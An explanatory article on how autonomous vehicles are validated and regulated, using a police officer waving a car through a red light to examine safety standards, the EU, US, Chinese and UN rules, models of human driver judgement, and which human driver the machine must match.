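# Validating Autonomous Vehicles and Robots That Replace Human Judgement

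## What is being validated, and who decides

Validating an autonomous vehicle means showing that it does what is needed on real roads, including in situations its designers did not specify. These vehicles have an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision. Robotaxis of this kind already carry passengers in American and Chinese cities, and regulators spent much of 2026 writing rules for them. The rules are difficult to write because human drivers rely on judgement, and scientists do not fully understand how they exercise it.

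When a police officer at a junction waves a driver through a red light, the driver has to combine the traffic code, what they can see, and a guess about what the officer wants. Most drivers do this without much thought. Under the code, an authorised officer's directions generally override the signal, but the driver (or the car's cameras) can see only a figure in a dark jacket moving an arm, and has to infer that the figure is an officer. Even when that is certain, the wave still has to be interpreted. It may be meant for this car, the bus beside it or a colleague across the street, and it may mean "go now", "go once the ambulance has passed" or "turn here, the road ahead is shut". A driver works it out from where the officer is looking, what the other cars are doing, and some idea of why an officer would be standing there.

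A designer can write a rule that the vehicle should treat a red light as green if a police officer signals it to proceed. Each term in that rule then needs its own rule. A road worker with a flag often has authority to direct traffic. A bystander at a fresh crash usually has none, though it is generally wise to do as the bystander asks. An officer may beckon a car towards a cyclist the officer has not seen. Even if the designer adds all these exceptions, the list will be incomplete, because people at junctions will keep creating new cases. Judgement here means choosing an action when neither the rules nor the sensor data settle what to do.

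### Checking against a specification and checking against the world

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which means checking that it does what is needed in the world, including what the specification left out. For example, where an officer is directing traffic at a junction, engineers could verify that an autonomous car moves off within two seconds whenever its software labels a gesture "proceed". But the car could pass that check every time and still move off when the officer is waving to a bus.

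*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces how the industry's standards gradually came to recognise this distinction. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from malfunctions and implicitly assumes that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and treats an incomplete specification as a hazard source in its own right, but still presumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before release. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, accepts that considerable uncertainty may remain at launch and requires developers to keep learning from the field. Both ISO standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable, so someone has to make that judgement.

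Developers narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they built the system for. An ODD can exclude snow or motorways, but police officers are hard to exclude because they turn up wherever there is traffic.

Within the ODD, testers try the system in scenarios, either in simulation, on a track or on a road. A scenario is a described sequence of traffic events. The officer's wave can become one scenario, or a thousand if testers vary the officer's clothing and position, but somebody has to have thought of or recorded each one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In it, the developer has to explain why the tested scenarios are enough.

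### What the driver used to cover

Gaps in the specification matter less in an ordinary car because the driver fills them. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, list four jobs that the machine must take over when there is no driver. It has to handle objects and events that its specification doesn't list, enforce its own operating limits, fit in with the other people and services that use the road, and stay within legal and ethical constraints that nobody has quantified as risk.

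A safety argument for an aircraft can assume that the pilot will decline to fly into a storm, but an ADS has to detect for itself when conditions have gone beyond its ODD. This is hard because a system built by machine learning has difficulty detecting features that its training data never captured. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data in which too few people wear yellow. The system may then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person, and nothing would prompt it to slow down or ask for help.

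Their paper also describes the reverse of the case with the officer at the junction. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi entered an intersection on a green light and hit a fire truck that was crossing on red with its siren and lights on, and a passenger was hurt. The robotaxi should have yielded to the fire truck despite the green light.

An automated vehicle that is unsure how to proceed usually stops. Regulators use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a system seeks when it cannot continue safely. Stopping makes sense as a way to avoid collisions, but a car that stops because its software cannot interpret a police officer's signals becomes another obstruction at the junction she is trying to clear. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that the fire department later raised to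 74. None of the incidents definitively led to injury, but they took up the crews' time and attention, a kind of harm that older definitions of vehicle safety barely cover.

How many hazards a developer can find before launch depends on how they are distributed. If a few kinds account for most of the risk, testing will find them. If the risk is spread across a very large number of rare kinds (a heavy-tailed distribution), a growing fleet will keep encountering new ones for years. Koopman and Widen think the second possibility is too likely to ignore. Their evidence is a collection of incidents without rates, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often, and they acknowledge that human drivers make all the same mistakes.

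Some of the judgement can be returned to people through remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the system but does not steer it. An assistant looking through the car's cameras might well understand the officer's wave. Koopman and Widen treat this as an interim measure, since the operator of a large fleet cannot afford many such helpers. Remote assistance also means validating the worker and the mobile connection as well as the car. The connection can fail, as it did when a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the phone network and a mass stranding of robotaxis followed.

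### Who gives permission

Governments assess whether a vehicle is safe enough at different points. Under type approval, the European system, an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies this system to fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, running between fixed points on a predefined route, and parking themselves. The manufacturer documents its system, describes its testing and declares the vehicle free from unreasonable risk. The approval authority or its technical service then assesses this submission against the regulation's requirements.

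The regulation also defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because this definition compares total risk, a car could mishandle every encounter with a police officer and still not pose an "unreasonable risk" under the definition alone, provided it performed well enough elsewhere.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that driverless vehicles have so far entered the European market through a small-series scheme limited to 1,500 registrations of a type per year. It starts to lift that limit, but only for automated valet parking. The Commission's stated reason is that the technology and the supporting rules on steering and braking are ready. It must also help that driving in a car park at no more than 30 km/h is about as limited and predictable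 as driving gets. The amendment can therefore list test scenarios and have the approval authority set the pass marks, which would be far more ambitious for a city centre. Approval also doesn't settle where a vehicle may drive, because member states keep the right to regulate its circulation in traffic.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without any authority examining the vehicles first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls, if a vehicle fails to meet a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, wipers and displays, and none sets a level of driving competence for an ADS.

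That may change. NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was beginning a rulemaking on ADS performance requirements, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The governing statute requires any resulting standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. This requirement is hard to apply to judgement. A stopping distance is already objective, but a sensible response to a police officer becomes objective only when someone turns it into a test with a particular dummy and gesture, which covers much less than the original ability.

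Federal oversight relies largely on exemptions and crash reports. A vehicle with no steering wheel may be unable to meet standards that assume a human driver, so its maker applies for an exemption. NHTSA now attaches operating terms that it can widen or tighten as the system develops. Companies must also report certain crashes. Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies under the reporting order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency is also replacing its 2017 voluntary guidance. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces chapter-by-chapter drafts, and the proposed topics include how vehicles should deal with emergency responders.

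States decide who may drive on their roads, and some require permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, while the state's Public Utilities Commission separately authorises companies to carry paying passengers. Other states have asked for much less, so a company may start a driverless service there before any authority has examined how its cars drive. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, aims to replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

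China has adopted a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where the system drives but a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where the system needs no such person within its ODD. It does not cover automated parking. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, closed-course and road tests before deployment. Cheng's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that a Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. According to TechNode, the final text, GB 44721-2026, also covers remote assistance and replaces a recommended standard from 2024.

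A second Chinese measure would come closer to covering the case of the officer at the junction. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published for comment in August 2026, would require an automated vehicle to pass a traffic-rules test, run by a qualified institution, when its maker applies for permission to produce or import it. A draft standard for the content of such a test followed in September. Both appear in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler warns that it is not authoritative. A rules test can reasonably include an officer's signals, since the traffic code gives them legal force. But examiners would need signals plain enough for everyone to agree on the right response, so the test would leave out the hard cases, where people disagree.

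### The United Nations framework

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body known as WP.29, is trying to join these systems together. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two instruments with closely matching technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also accommodates countries without type approval, including the United States. The session record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in the consensus vote for the GTR, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

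The forum's adoption of the two instruments did not bring either into force. In its treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still described Regulation No. 185 as a draft. Contracting parties have six months from that date to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and will enter into force on the day of its adoption. As of early December 2026, the objection period is still open, and it ends in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* forecast that the rules would be in force about a month after the June vote, which does not fit this timetable.

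The GTR is already in the global registry, but it does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country writes it into law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of it, and to explain in writing if it concludes that it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not write the text into law, though it may well influence what American regulators consider credible evidence. China told the drafting group in January that its national rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions.

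Under both instruments, a manufacturer must meet the same main requirements. It must run a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for handling risk from development through to operation on the road. It must combine simulation, track and public-road testing, and show that the test methods are credible, so that an authority can treat a good simulation result as evidence about the real vehicle. It must also present a safety case. After release, it must monitor the fleet, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities, and the vehicles must record data that others can use for checks. The law firm Bennett Jones adds, in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, that the ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, meaning one who is skilled, attentive and unimpaired, and may not rely on learning that modifies the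 system in real time.

The list does not include numerical pass marks. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft that Sidley describes sets general performance requirements. The system's driving must not cause a collision, and the system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to the driving task. A police officer in a junction is certainly relevant, but the requirement doesn't specify how the system should respond to her.

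This choice is defensible because the list of cases is unfinished. An argument can cover situations that no test catalogue contains, and a fixed catalogue would encourage manufacturers to design for its tests. But relying on an argument leaves much of the judging to the people who review it rather than to track tests, and two authorities may interpret the same evidence differently. The forum's working party on automated vehicles adopted a guidance and interpretation document in September 2026 to reduce that risk, but the guidance is not binding and the forum has yet to give it final approval.

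The people who wrote the rules have openly acknowledged gaps in them. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises papers for a drafting group's meeting in October. One British paper identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. Another distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving and proposes considering rules for how an ADS should perform when expected remote help does not arrive. Japan asked how the rules should treat "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. Such a model may respond more flexibly to unusual situations, but investigators may be unable to find out why the vehicle moved off when the officer waved, or to reproduce the decision afterwards.

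Even the definition of "other road user" is unsettled. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that it should include animals, and some attendees wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The attendees deferred the question to a later meeting. In November seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, asked the forum to authorise at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

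## Describing the human judgement to be replaced

The UN rules don't specify what a good response to a police officer is. Testing for one requires a description of what a competent driver does at the junction, detailed enough for a tester to notice when a machine does something different.

Human-factors specialists call this kind of work cognitive task analysis. An analyst watches people perform the task, interviews them about difficult cases, and divides the performance into abilities that could fail separately. One way to check the division is to look for two situations that differ in a single respect and call for different actions. A driver who lacks the ability will act the same way in both. Applied to an officer waving a driver through a red light, the method gives something like this:

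| Ability | What the driver has to do | Two situations that expose its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Pick out the officer early enough to act | A crowded kerb with an officer signalling; the same kerb without one |
| Recognising authority | Decide whether this person may direct traffic | An officer beckons; a newspaper seller in a yellow vest makes the same movement |
| Reading intention | Work out whom the gesture addresses and what it asks | The officer waves while facing the car; she waves while facing the bus beside it |
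| Ranking the gesture above the signal | Let a valid instruction override the light, then return to obeying the light | The officer waves the car through on red; the light is red and she has walked away |
| Predicting others | Judge whether the cross traffic has understood her too | The crossing cars have stopped; one is still approaching at speed |
| Knowing when one is unsure | Realise that the evidence does not settle the matter, and slow down or look for more | A plain beckoning; a half-raised arm that could mean stop or go |

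Drivers rely partly on hearing to notice an officer and understand her intention. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes that vehicles use sirens and whistles as cues that a junction is not working normally, and to help identify which vehicle a guide is addressing with a gesture. An arm pointing at the windscreen is much less ambiguous when it follows a whistle blast.

Software has performed poorly at recognising the gestures themselves. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested how well general-purpose models that take in images and answer in text could label traffic gestures without training on the task. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed gestures and false labels, were between 0.14 and 0.39, against an expert baseline of 0.70. The models date from early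 2025 and newer ones may well do better, so the expert figure will probably stay useful for longer. If experts reach only 0.70, some gestures may have no label that everyone would accept, and a test with a single right answer partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the answers.

Explicit gestures are also rare. Research cited in *Gesture Matters* (2026) found that pedestrians make small head and eye movements almost 90% of the time before crossing, while fewer than 2% use an explicit gesture. A vehicle that cannot read them will therefore score almost as well on any measure of average performance, even though these gestures become necessary in deadlocks, which the formal rules cannot resolve.

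Ebert and Weyrich (2019) describe function tests, which divide driving into sensing, deciding and acting, and rate them as insufficient to validate a complete system. Checking the six abilities one at a time and adding up the results would have the same weakness. In the officer's case, it is fairly clear why, since the abilities affect one another. A driver who is unsure whether the figure is an officer looks for longer and watches what the other cars do, and if they start to move, that is evidence about what the officer's wave meant.

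### What the general frameworks offer

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of industrial plants, proposed in 1983 that people control their actions at three levels. At the skill level, they act smoothly and without conscious attention, as a driver does when holding a lane. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored response, such as stopping at a red light. At the knowledge level, they face a new situation and reason from their goals and their understanding of how things work, as a driver probably does, at least briefly, when faced with a red light, a waving officer and an oncoming ambulance all at once.

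Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, used these levels in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) to assess which tasks machines could take over, and added a level of expertise above Rasmussen's three. She judged skill-level tasks the best candidates, provided the sensors are reliable, and rule-level tasks reasonable ones where the rules are well established. The case for automation weakens as uncertainty grows, and she would leave work that needs knowledge and expertise largely to people. The scheme fits some of the history, since lane-keeping systems reached the market long before robotaxis did.

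But Rasmussen's levels describe how a person is working, not the task itself. A commuter who passes that officer every morning handles the wave at the rule level, while a visitor handles the same wave at the knowledge level. The levels can also mislead us about which tasks are hard for machines. People recognise a uniform without effort, but engineers spent decades getting computers to pick out pedestrians at all. A system that has learned from recorded driving need not have separate levels, so its difficult cases may differ from a person's.

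Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which she set out in full in 1995, describes what a person needs to know to act well. Its three parts are perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Researchers measure situation awareness by freezing a simulator without warning, blanking the screens, and asking the participant what was there and what was about to happen. Engineers can do something similar with an automated vehicle whose software keeps an explicit list of objects and predicted paths, though not easily with an end-to-end model.

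Endsley deliberately separated awareness from choice, so the theory doesn't cover how a driver who is fully aware of both the officer and the red light decides which to obey. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 that "loss of situation awareness" often only redescribes an accident, because it means only that the driver did not know something that turned out to matter.

Dual-process theories, which Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking that occupies working memory. Most drivers have crossed many junctions out of habit and thought deliberately only when something odd happened. The theories are much vaguer about how a person detects that habit is not enough, which is the ability a validator would most like to see specified. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the features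 assigned to each kind of thinking do not consistently occur together. Skilled driving is fast and takes little attention, but it is also intentional and controllable, which the simple version of the theory reserves for slow thinking.

Cognitive architectures are more exact because they run as programs. The best known, ACT-R and SOAR, combine perception, memory and movement in one simulated mind with limited capacity, and modellers use them to predict delays and errors when a person has too much to do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, reports that their parameters are psychologically meaningful and that they have been validated against human data. It also lists their limitations: modellers have to write the rules by hand, the simulated environments are simple, and the architectures are poorly suited to continuous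 control such as steering. Modelling the officer at the junction this way would again require a list of exceptions that nobody can finish.

### Why asking drivers is not enough

Asking experienced drivers for such rules is unreliable, because people are poor at identifying the reasons for their own judgements. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and explained their choice by the quality of the knit or the material. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

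To change lanes, a driver turns the wheel one way and then the other way by a similar amount to straighten the car. Guy Wallis, Astros Chatziastros and Heinrich Bülthoff found in 2002 that drivers in a simulator left out the second movement when they had to change lanes without seeing the road. These people routinely changed lanes correctly when they could see, but they evidently had no accurate plan of the manoeuvre that they could have passed on to an engineer.

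Interviews still have some value. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to during a task, even if their later explanations of why they acted are unreliable. A driver's running commentary can therefore show that she was watching the officer's eyes. It is much weaker evidence of how much weight she gave the eyes relative to the movement of the cars, which an analyst has to determine by varying the two and observing what drivers do. Hazard perception tests also measure behaviour, by recording when a person responds.

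### What computational models have achieved

*Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) models how road users deal with one another. Markkula's group started with five things that drivers and pedestrians are known to do and investigated what a simulated person must be able to think to reproduce them, whereas most modellers start with recorded movements and minimise the average error of their predictions.

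Two of the five behaviours concern drivers. They speed up slightly to deny a pedestrian priority (priority assertion), and they brake harder than they need to when giving way, so they stop well short of the crossing (short-stopping). The other three concern pedestrians, who hesitate in front of cars that are giving way, hesitate in front of cars that are not, and often step out before a yielding car has fully stopped.

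In the model, a simulated driver or pedestrian repeatedly compares small adjustments of speed. The value of an adjustment depends on what the other person may do:

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × V(a | b), summed over every b

Here a is an action open to the driver, such as braking harder, and b is something the pedestrian might do. P(b | a) is the driver's estimate of how likely b is if the driver does a, and V(a | b) is the value to the driver of doing a if the pedestrian does b. The simulated person makes an adjustment once its accumulated value exceeds that of carrying on unchanged by a set threshold.

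The researchers built many versions of this model, each with a different set of psychological assumptions, and searched a wide range of parameter values for each. In the simplest version, simulated road users looked half a second ahead and valued progress, comfort, priority rules and staying off a collision course. This version reproduced only two of the five behaviours: hesitating in front of yielding cars and stepping into the road early. When the researchers added a theory of mind, meaning an estimate of what the other person intends, some versions reproduced hesitation in front of cars that were not yielding, but none produced short-stopping or priority assertion.

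Those two appeared when the simulated driver also valued the longer-term future and accounted for its influence on the pedestrian. This driver wants the pedestrian to cross soon so that it can get going again. Braking harder makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, so the extra braking gains the driver more than it loses, and an observer would call it a signal.

These versions no longer hesitated in front of cars that keep coming, and the hesitation returned only when the researchers added noise to what the pedestrian sees. A pedestrian may be equally likely to judge the car's arrival too early or too late, but only a car that arrives sooner than expected could hit them. The noise therefore lowers the expected value of walking straight on, so the simulated pedestrian slows down.

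The group then ran an experiment in which 60 people in virtual reality decided when to cross in front of approaching vehicles, in 7,200 trials. When a vehicle was giving way, some crossed early and others waited until it had nearly stopped. Only versions of the model that combined Bayesian perception (weighing noisy observations against expectations) with evidence accumulation (building up support for an action until it reaches a threshold) predicted both behaviours. In a final test, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators, 1,280 times in all. The model predicted well how the order of passing changed with the timing and with the presence of a zebra crossing, although it had not been fitted to those data.

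Because predicting unseen data is a much harder test than fitting known data, this result is about the best evidence available that road interaction draws on several mental processes at once. But its limits are large. The model covers only one driver and one pedestrian on straight, crossing paths, with no gestures and no third party. Its drivers assert priority more weakly than real ones, and with some parameter values they get stuck at a standstill. Markkula and colleagues also point out that an entirely different theory might explain the same data equally well. The brain might use learned shortcuts that link what a person sees directly to what they do, without predicting anything. The study ruled out only simpler versions of its own model.

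Researchers who study interactions between drivers have come to a similar view. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* notes that game-theoretic models assume people rationally maximise their own benefit, and *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that simple rational models cannot explain how people behave in traffic.

Later work has widened the range of situations to include emergencies. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), Schumann, Engström and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and the robotaxi company Waymo, used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep its expected surprise low. The simulated driver imagines several futures for the other vehicle, favouring those in which that vehicle obeys the rules, and makes a new plan once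 enough surprise has built up. The team tuned the model by hand on two kinds of emergency, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turns right on red without giving way. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of human drivers in a simulator, though with only 26 human responses for each variant of the scenario.

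The model resembles people partly because it makes similar mistakes. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, most human drivers crashed, and the simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. In the intersection scenario, it avoided nearly every collision once they removed its expectation that others obey the rules. A faithful model of human judgement can therefore include poor judgement, which matters because developers use simpler models of human response timing as the standard their vehicles must meet.

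Human behaviour at ordinary crossings has proved hard to reproduce. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian together by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. They compared the results with recordings from a real zebra crossing. Giving both agents imperfect vision and human limits on movement cut the average error in their final positions from 11.8 metres to 5.4. But where the real car had gone first, the simulated pedestrian usually went first. The real crossing was raised and worked as a speed bump, and when the researchers added a bump to the simulation, the simulated drivers either ignored it or stopped in front of it.

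The pedestrian model in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) handles several lanes and many vehicles. The simulated pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the far side, loses 120 if a vehicle hits it, and loses a small amount for every moment that passes. With these incentives and human-like limits, it reproduced the direction of ten known effects in crossing behaviour, such as more hesitation in dense traffic. It also collided with a vehicle in 7.5% of 10,000 attempts, which is well above any real rate. The designers chose the rewards, and the model does not infer anyone's intentions or understand the scene, so it could not follow a police officer's directions.

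*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) fits a linear formula to data from 50 people who met automated cars at a simulated intersection, without relying on a theory of the driver. The formula predicts a person's acceleration from the recent positions of both vehicles. It reproduced the expected pattern of braking, waiting and moving off in 19 of the 31 groups of trials. The formula describes what these drivers did at this intersection, and gives no reason to expect the same behaviour at another.

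### Three gaps

Psychologists do not agree on how drivers judge a situation. Markkula's model, active inference and the learned shortcuts that Markkula's group left open as a possibility describe quite different mechanisms, and the existing data do not show which is correct. More experiments may narrow the choice. For now, an engineer who builds a vehicle to "reason as a driver does" is relying on one of several competing theories.

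Nobody has a complete list of the abilities that drivers use, either. The six in the table came from thinking about a single junction, and a different incident might add a seventh, such as remembering that the officer has already waved this car on once. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the "semantic gap". They trace it to the complexity of the surroundings and of the system, and to the transfer of decisions that used to need human interpretation. A machine learning system can pick up from examples what nobody managed to write down, but Burton and colleagues observe that the developer must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which needs much of the missing description. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adds that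 conventional software has this problem too.

Even with a complete list, a machine and a person that behave alike in every case tested may behave differently in the next one. A car that has learned to obey raised arms in yellow vests will act the same as a car that can recognise authority if only officers raise their arms in the tests, but the two will act differently when a newspaper seller in a yellow vest stretches.

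In their research on crossings, Wang, Dogar and Markkula trained a model for comparison that directly copied the recorded drivers and pedestrians, then tested it on the same encounters it had learned from. When the model ran freely, its car sometimes braked to a halt for a pedestrian who had already crossed. They also cite earlier work in which models with a low average error in predicting vehicles' paths failed to reproduce courtesy lane changes. Inferring how someone will drive from a sample of their driving is safer with humans, because a new driver has the same kind of body, a childhood among other people and a fear of injury in common with the drivers who passed the test before. Nobody has shown that an automated driving system has enough in common with those drivers for the same inference to hold.

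### Whether validation needs a theory of the mind

Some engineers would reply that validation needs good outcomes, not a theory of human judgement. Medicine has a respectable precedent for this view. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. If trials can show that a drug helps without anyone understanding why, a record of safe driving should be able to show that a vehicle is safe, even if no one understands how its software or the drivers it replaces make decisions.

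The argument is good where its conditions hold. A drug trial assigns patients at random, so the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance. It enrols enough patients for the outcome to occur many times. The tablet stays chemically the same after approval, and future patients' bodies work much like those of the patients in the trial. Regulators rely on theory when they extend results beyond the patients sampled. For instance, they may accept adult results as evidence for children if the disease and the drug's action are similar enough in both.

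Driving can meet the condition about numbers, at least for crashes as a whole. Rushby, in *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, works out how far a clean record reaches. The probability of covering n kilometres without a serious failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

where p is the probability that the system has no serious fault, and f is the chance per kilometre that a faulty system fails. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so over long distances nearly everything depends on p, which has to come from an argument about how the system works. With no such argument, 100,000 clean kilometres give only modest confidence in the next 100,000. With a strong one, 20,000 are enough for high confidence.

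For a rate of five deaths per billion kilometres, Rushby would want to see 200 million kilometres without a failure. Broaddus and colleagues cite 400,000 trips a week for Waymo alone. At an assumed eight kilometres a trip, a fleet making that many trips would cover the distance in a little over a year. The outcome view has therefore become practicable for the overall rate of fatal crashes, and a regulator who asked only about that rate could manage without cognitive science.

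A fleet gathers less evidence about rare situations. Suppose one trip in 10,000 involves an officer directing traffic. The same fleet would meet about 2,000 officers a year, spread across every kind of junction, weather and gesture, and most of its mistakes would cause delays rather than crashes. The robotaxis that obstructed San Francisco's emergency crews would barely appear in a record of injuries. Rushby gives an example of how widely cases vary. In one fairly small dataset, 26 scenarios covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while covering the other half took 5,287.

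Stable conditions are harder to get than large amounts of data. Developers update their software over the air, and each update in effect creates a slightly different system. Unless somebody can argue that the old evidence still applies after the change, the count of kilometres without incident should start again. Companies also move into new cities, where the streets and the officers' habits differ.

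Other road users also change their behaviour, partly in response to the vehicles. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, warns that a vehicle's model of human behaviour can go out of date as people get used to automation, and mentions a survey which found that drivers would "bully" cautious automated cars. Simulator data from Broaddus and colleagues show how quickly people adjust. At one intersection, drivers braked as they approached an automated car that tended to give way, but accelerated when the car never did, because they expected it to be gone by the time they arrived. So if a company makes its cars more assertive, other drivers will behave differently than they did when the company measured the cars' safety.

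Operators choose where and when their autonomous cars drive rather than assigning them to trips at random, so researchers have to construct a comparable group of human drivers afterwards. This leaves more room for error than a randomised trial does.

The outcome view is therefore right that validation can proceed without a finished theory of the mind, but it still needs some reason to expect past results to carry over to new software, new streets and rare events. The machine's design can provide part of that reason. Rushby suggests designing a vehicle to act on an explicit model of its surroundings, then using road experience to check whether the model is accurate and more conventional verification to check whether the actions are safe if it is. Knowledge of human cognition helps more modestly, by suggesting what to test. For example, someone who only counted crashes would not think to compare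 how the same car responds to an officer facing it and an officer facing the bus.

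## Setting the human standard and modelling a reference driver

A tester who knows which situations to compare still needs a pass mark. Regulators nearly always base it on human drivers, but these include both excellent drivers and drunk ones, so someone has to choose which kind of driver the machine must match. To use that standard in a simulation, engineers must then model the chosen driver's behaviour numerically.

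### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on how safe automated vehicles should be compared with human drivers, during a review of automated vehicle law that ended in January 2022. They offered three standards, in descending order of safety: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. The order makes sense if a competent and careful driver also avoids some collisions that other people cause.

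No standard had majority support. Of the 89 responses, 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver who causes no at-fault accidents. The other 38 modified one of these standards or proposed something else.

Supporters of the average-driver standard mostly argued that delay would lead to avoidable deaths. A vehicle only 5 or 10% safer than human drivers would prevent some deaths immediately, and the technology should improve as companies use it. Five AI, a developer, warned that too high a standard would be impossible to reach, or to prove, before deployment. Existing crash statistics also provide a way to measure the average. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, put it at one accident in every 50,000 hours of driving, though it called this a back-of-the-envelope figure from American data.

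The average human crash rate is a flawed standard because it includes the worst drivers. As an invented example, suppose impaired drivers do 5% of all driving and crash ten times as often per kilometre as sober drivers. The average crash rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the sober rate. A machine 10% better than average would crash about 1.3 times as often as a sober driver, so a sober person would be safer driving themselves. Any population with a few very dangerous drivers shows the same pattern.

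The Law Commissions also argued that when a drunk driver kills someone, society treats the death as a crime and often imprisons the driver. If an automated vehicle caused the same crash while its fleet met an average-driver standard, they said, the regulator would have to treat the death as an acceptable part of the enterprise. As a possible compromise, they suggested comparing the machine with human drivers, excluding deaths and injuries caused by people who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit.

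The few who preferred the no-fault standard did so for practical reasons. ITS United Kingdom, a transport technology association, thought fault was easier to establish than what a competent and careful driver would have done, which would need detailed examination, probably in court. But a vehicle can make the roads less safe without being at fault. If it brakes hard for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the law will often blame the driver behind.

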